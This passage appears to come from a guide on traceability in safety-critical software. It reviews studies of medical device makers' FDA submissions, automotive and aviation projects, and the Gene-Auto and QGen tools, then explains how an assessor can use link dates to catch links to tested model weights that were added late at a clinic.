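The best evidence on how compliance works in practice comes from conventional software. Cleland-Huang and colleagues (2015) summarise an analysis of the links that medical device makers had submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). All the makers had made some attempt to follow the FDA's guidance, but almost all the submissions had serious defects. Links were missing, redundant or at the wrong level of detail, and it was very difficult to work out why individual links existed.

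A later analysis compared seven safety-critical projects in the automotive, aviation, medical and space industries with the guidelines for their fields, and found that none fully conformed. Seven is a small sample, but if 35% of all such projects fully conformed, a random sample of seven would include none of them only about 5% of the time. This is a rough guide, because the report doesn't describe the seven as a random sample.

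Engineers told Cleland-Huang that teams often add links as an afterthought, mainly to comply with regulations. Certifiers tend to accept an incomplete set, which encourages the next team to do the same. Shiva Nejati and colleagues observed how certifiers assess safety-critical software and found that the links between safety requirements and design often lacked the detail inspectors needed. Suppliers then had to fill the gaps afterwards, at high cost and sometimes with poor results.

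These findings show that links made for an auditor are often bad. They don't prove that making the links late is the cause, because nobody compared these links with ones made during the work. Teams may also have been confused about what to provide. Gilbert Regan, who studied medical device companies, notes that the standards these companies must follow differ in the links they require, and that many of the companies are small and have little experience of traceability.

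Waiting to create links can be reasonable while requirements are still changing. The developers of Gene-Auto, a code generator for safety-critical systems, did not link their source code and tests to requirements during that period because they judged that strict link management would be of little use. For its successor, QGen, they wrote the detailed requirements in the same files that define each module's public functions, which made it easy to update both together.

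The clinic is less free to wait, because any link to the tested weights that someone adds later without a record from the test is a guess.

Dates can help an assessor find such guesses. If the clinic ran its tests in March but someone created all 24 links in the week before a November audit, the assessor should ask where the version numbers came from and attempt step 4 on more than one result. A team that uses its links should have several flags from ordinary weeks, so the assessor can also ask to see one and what someone did about it.
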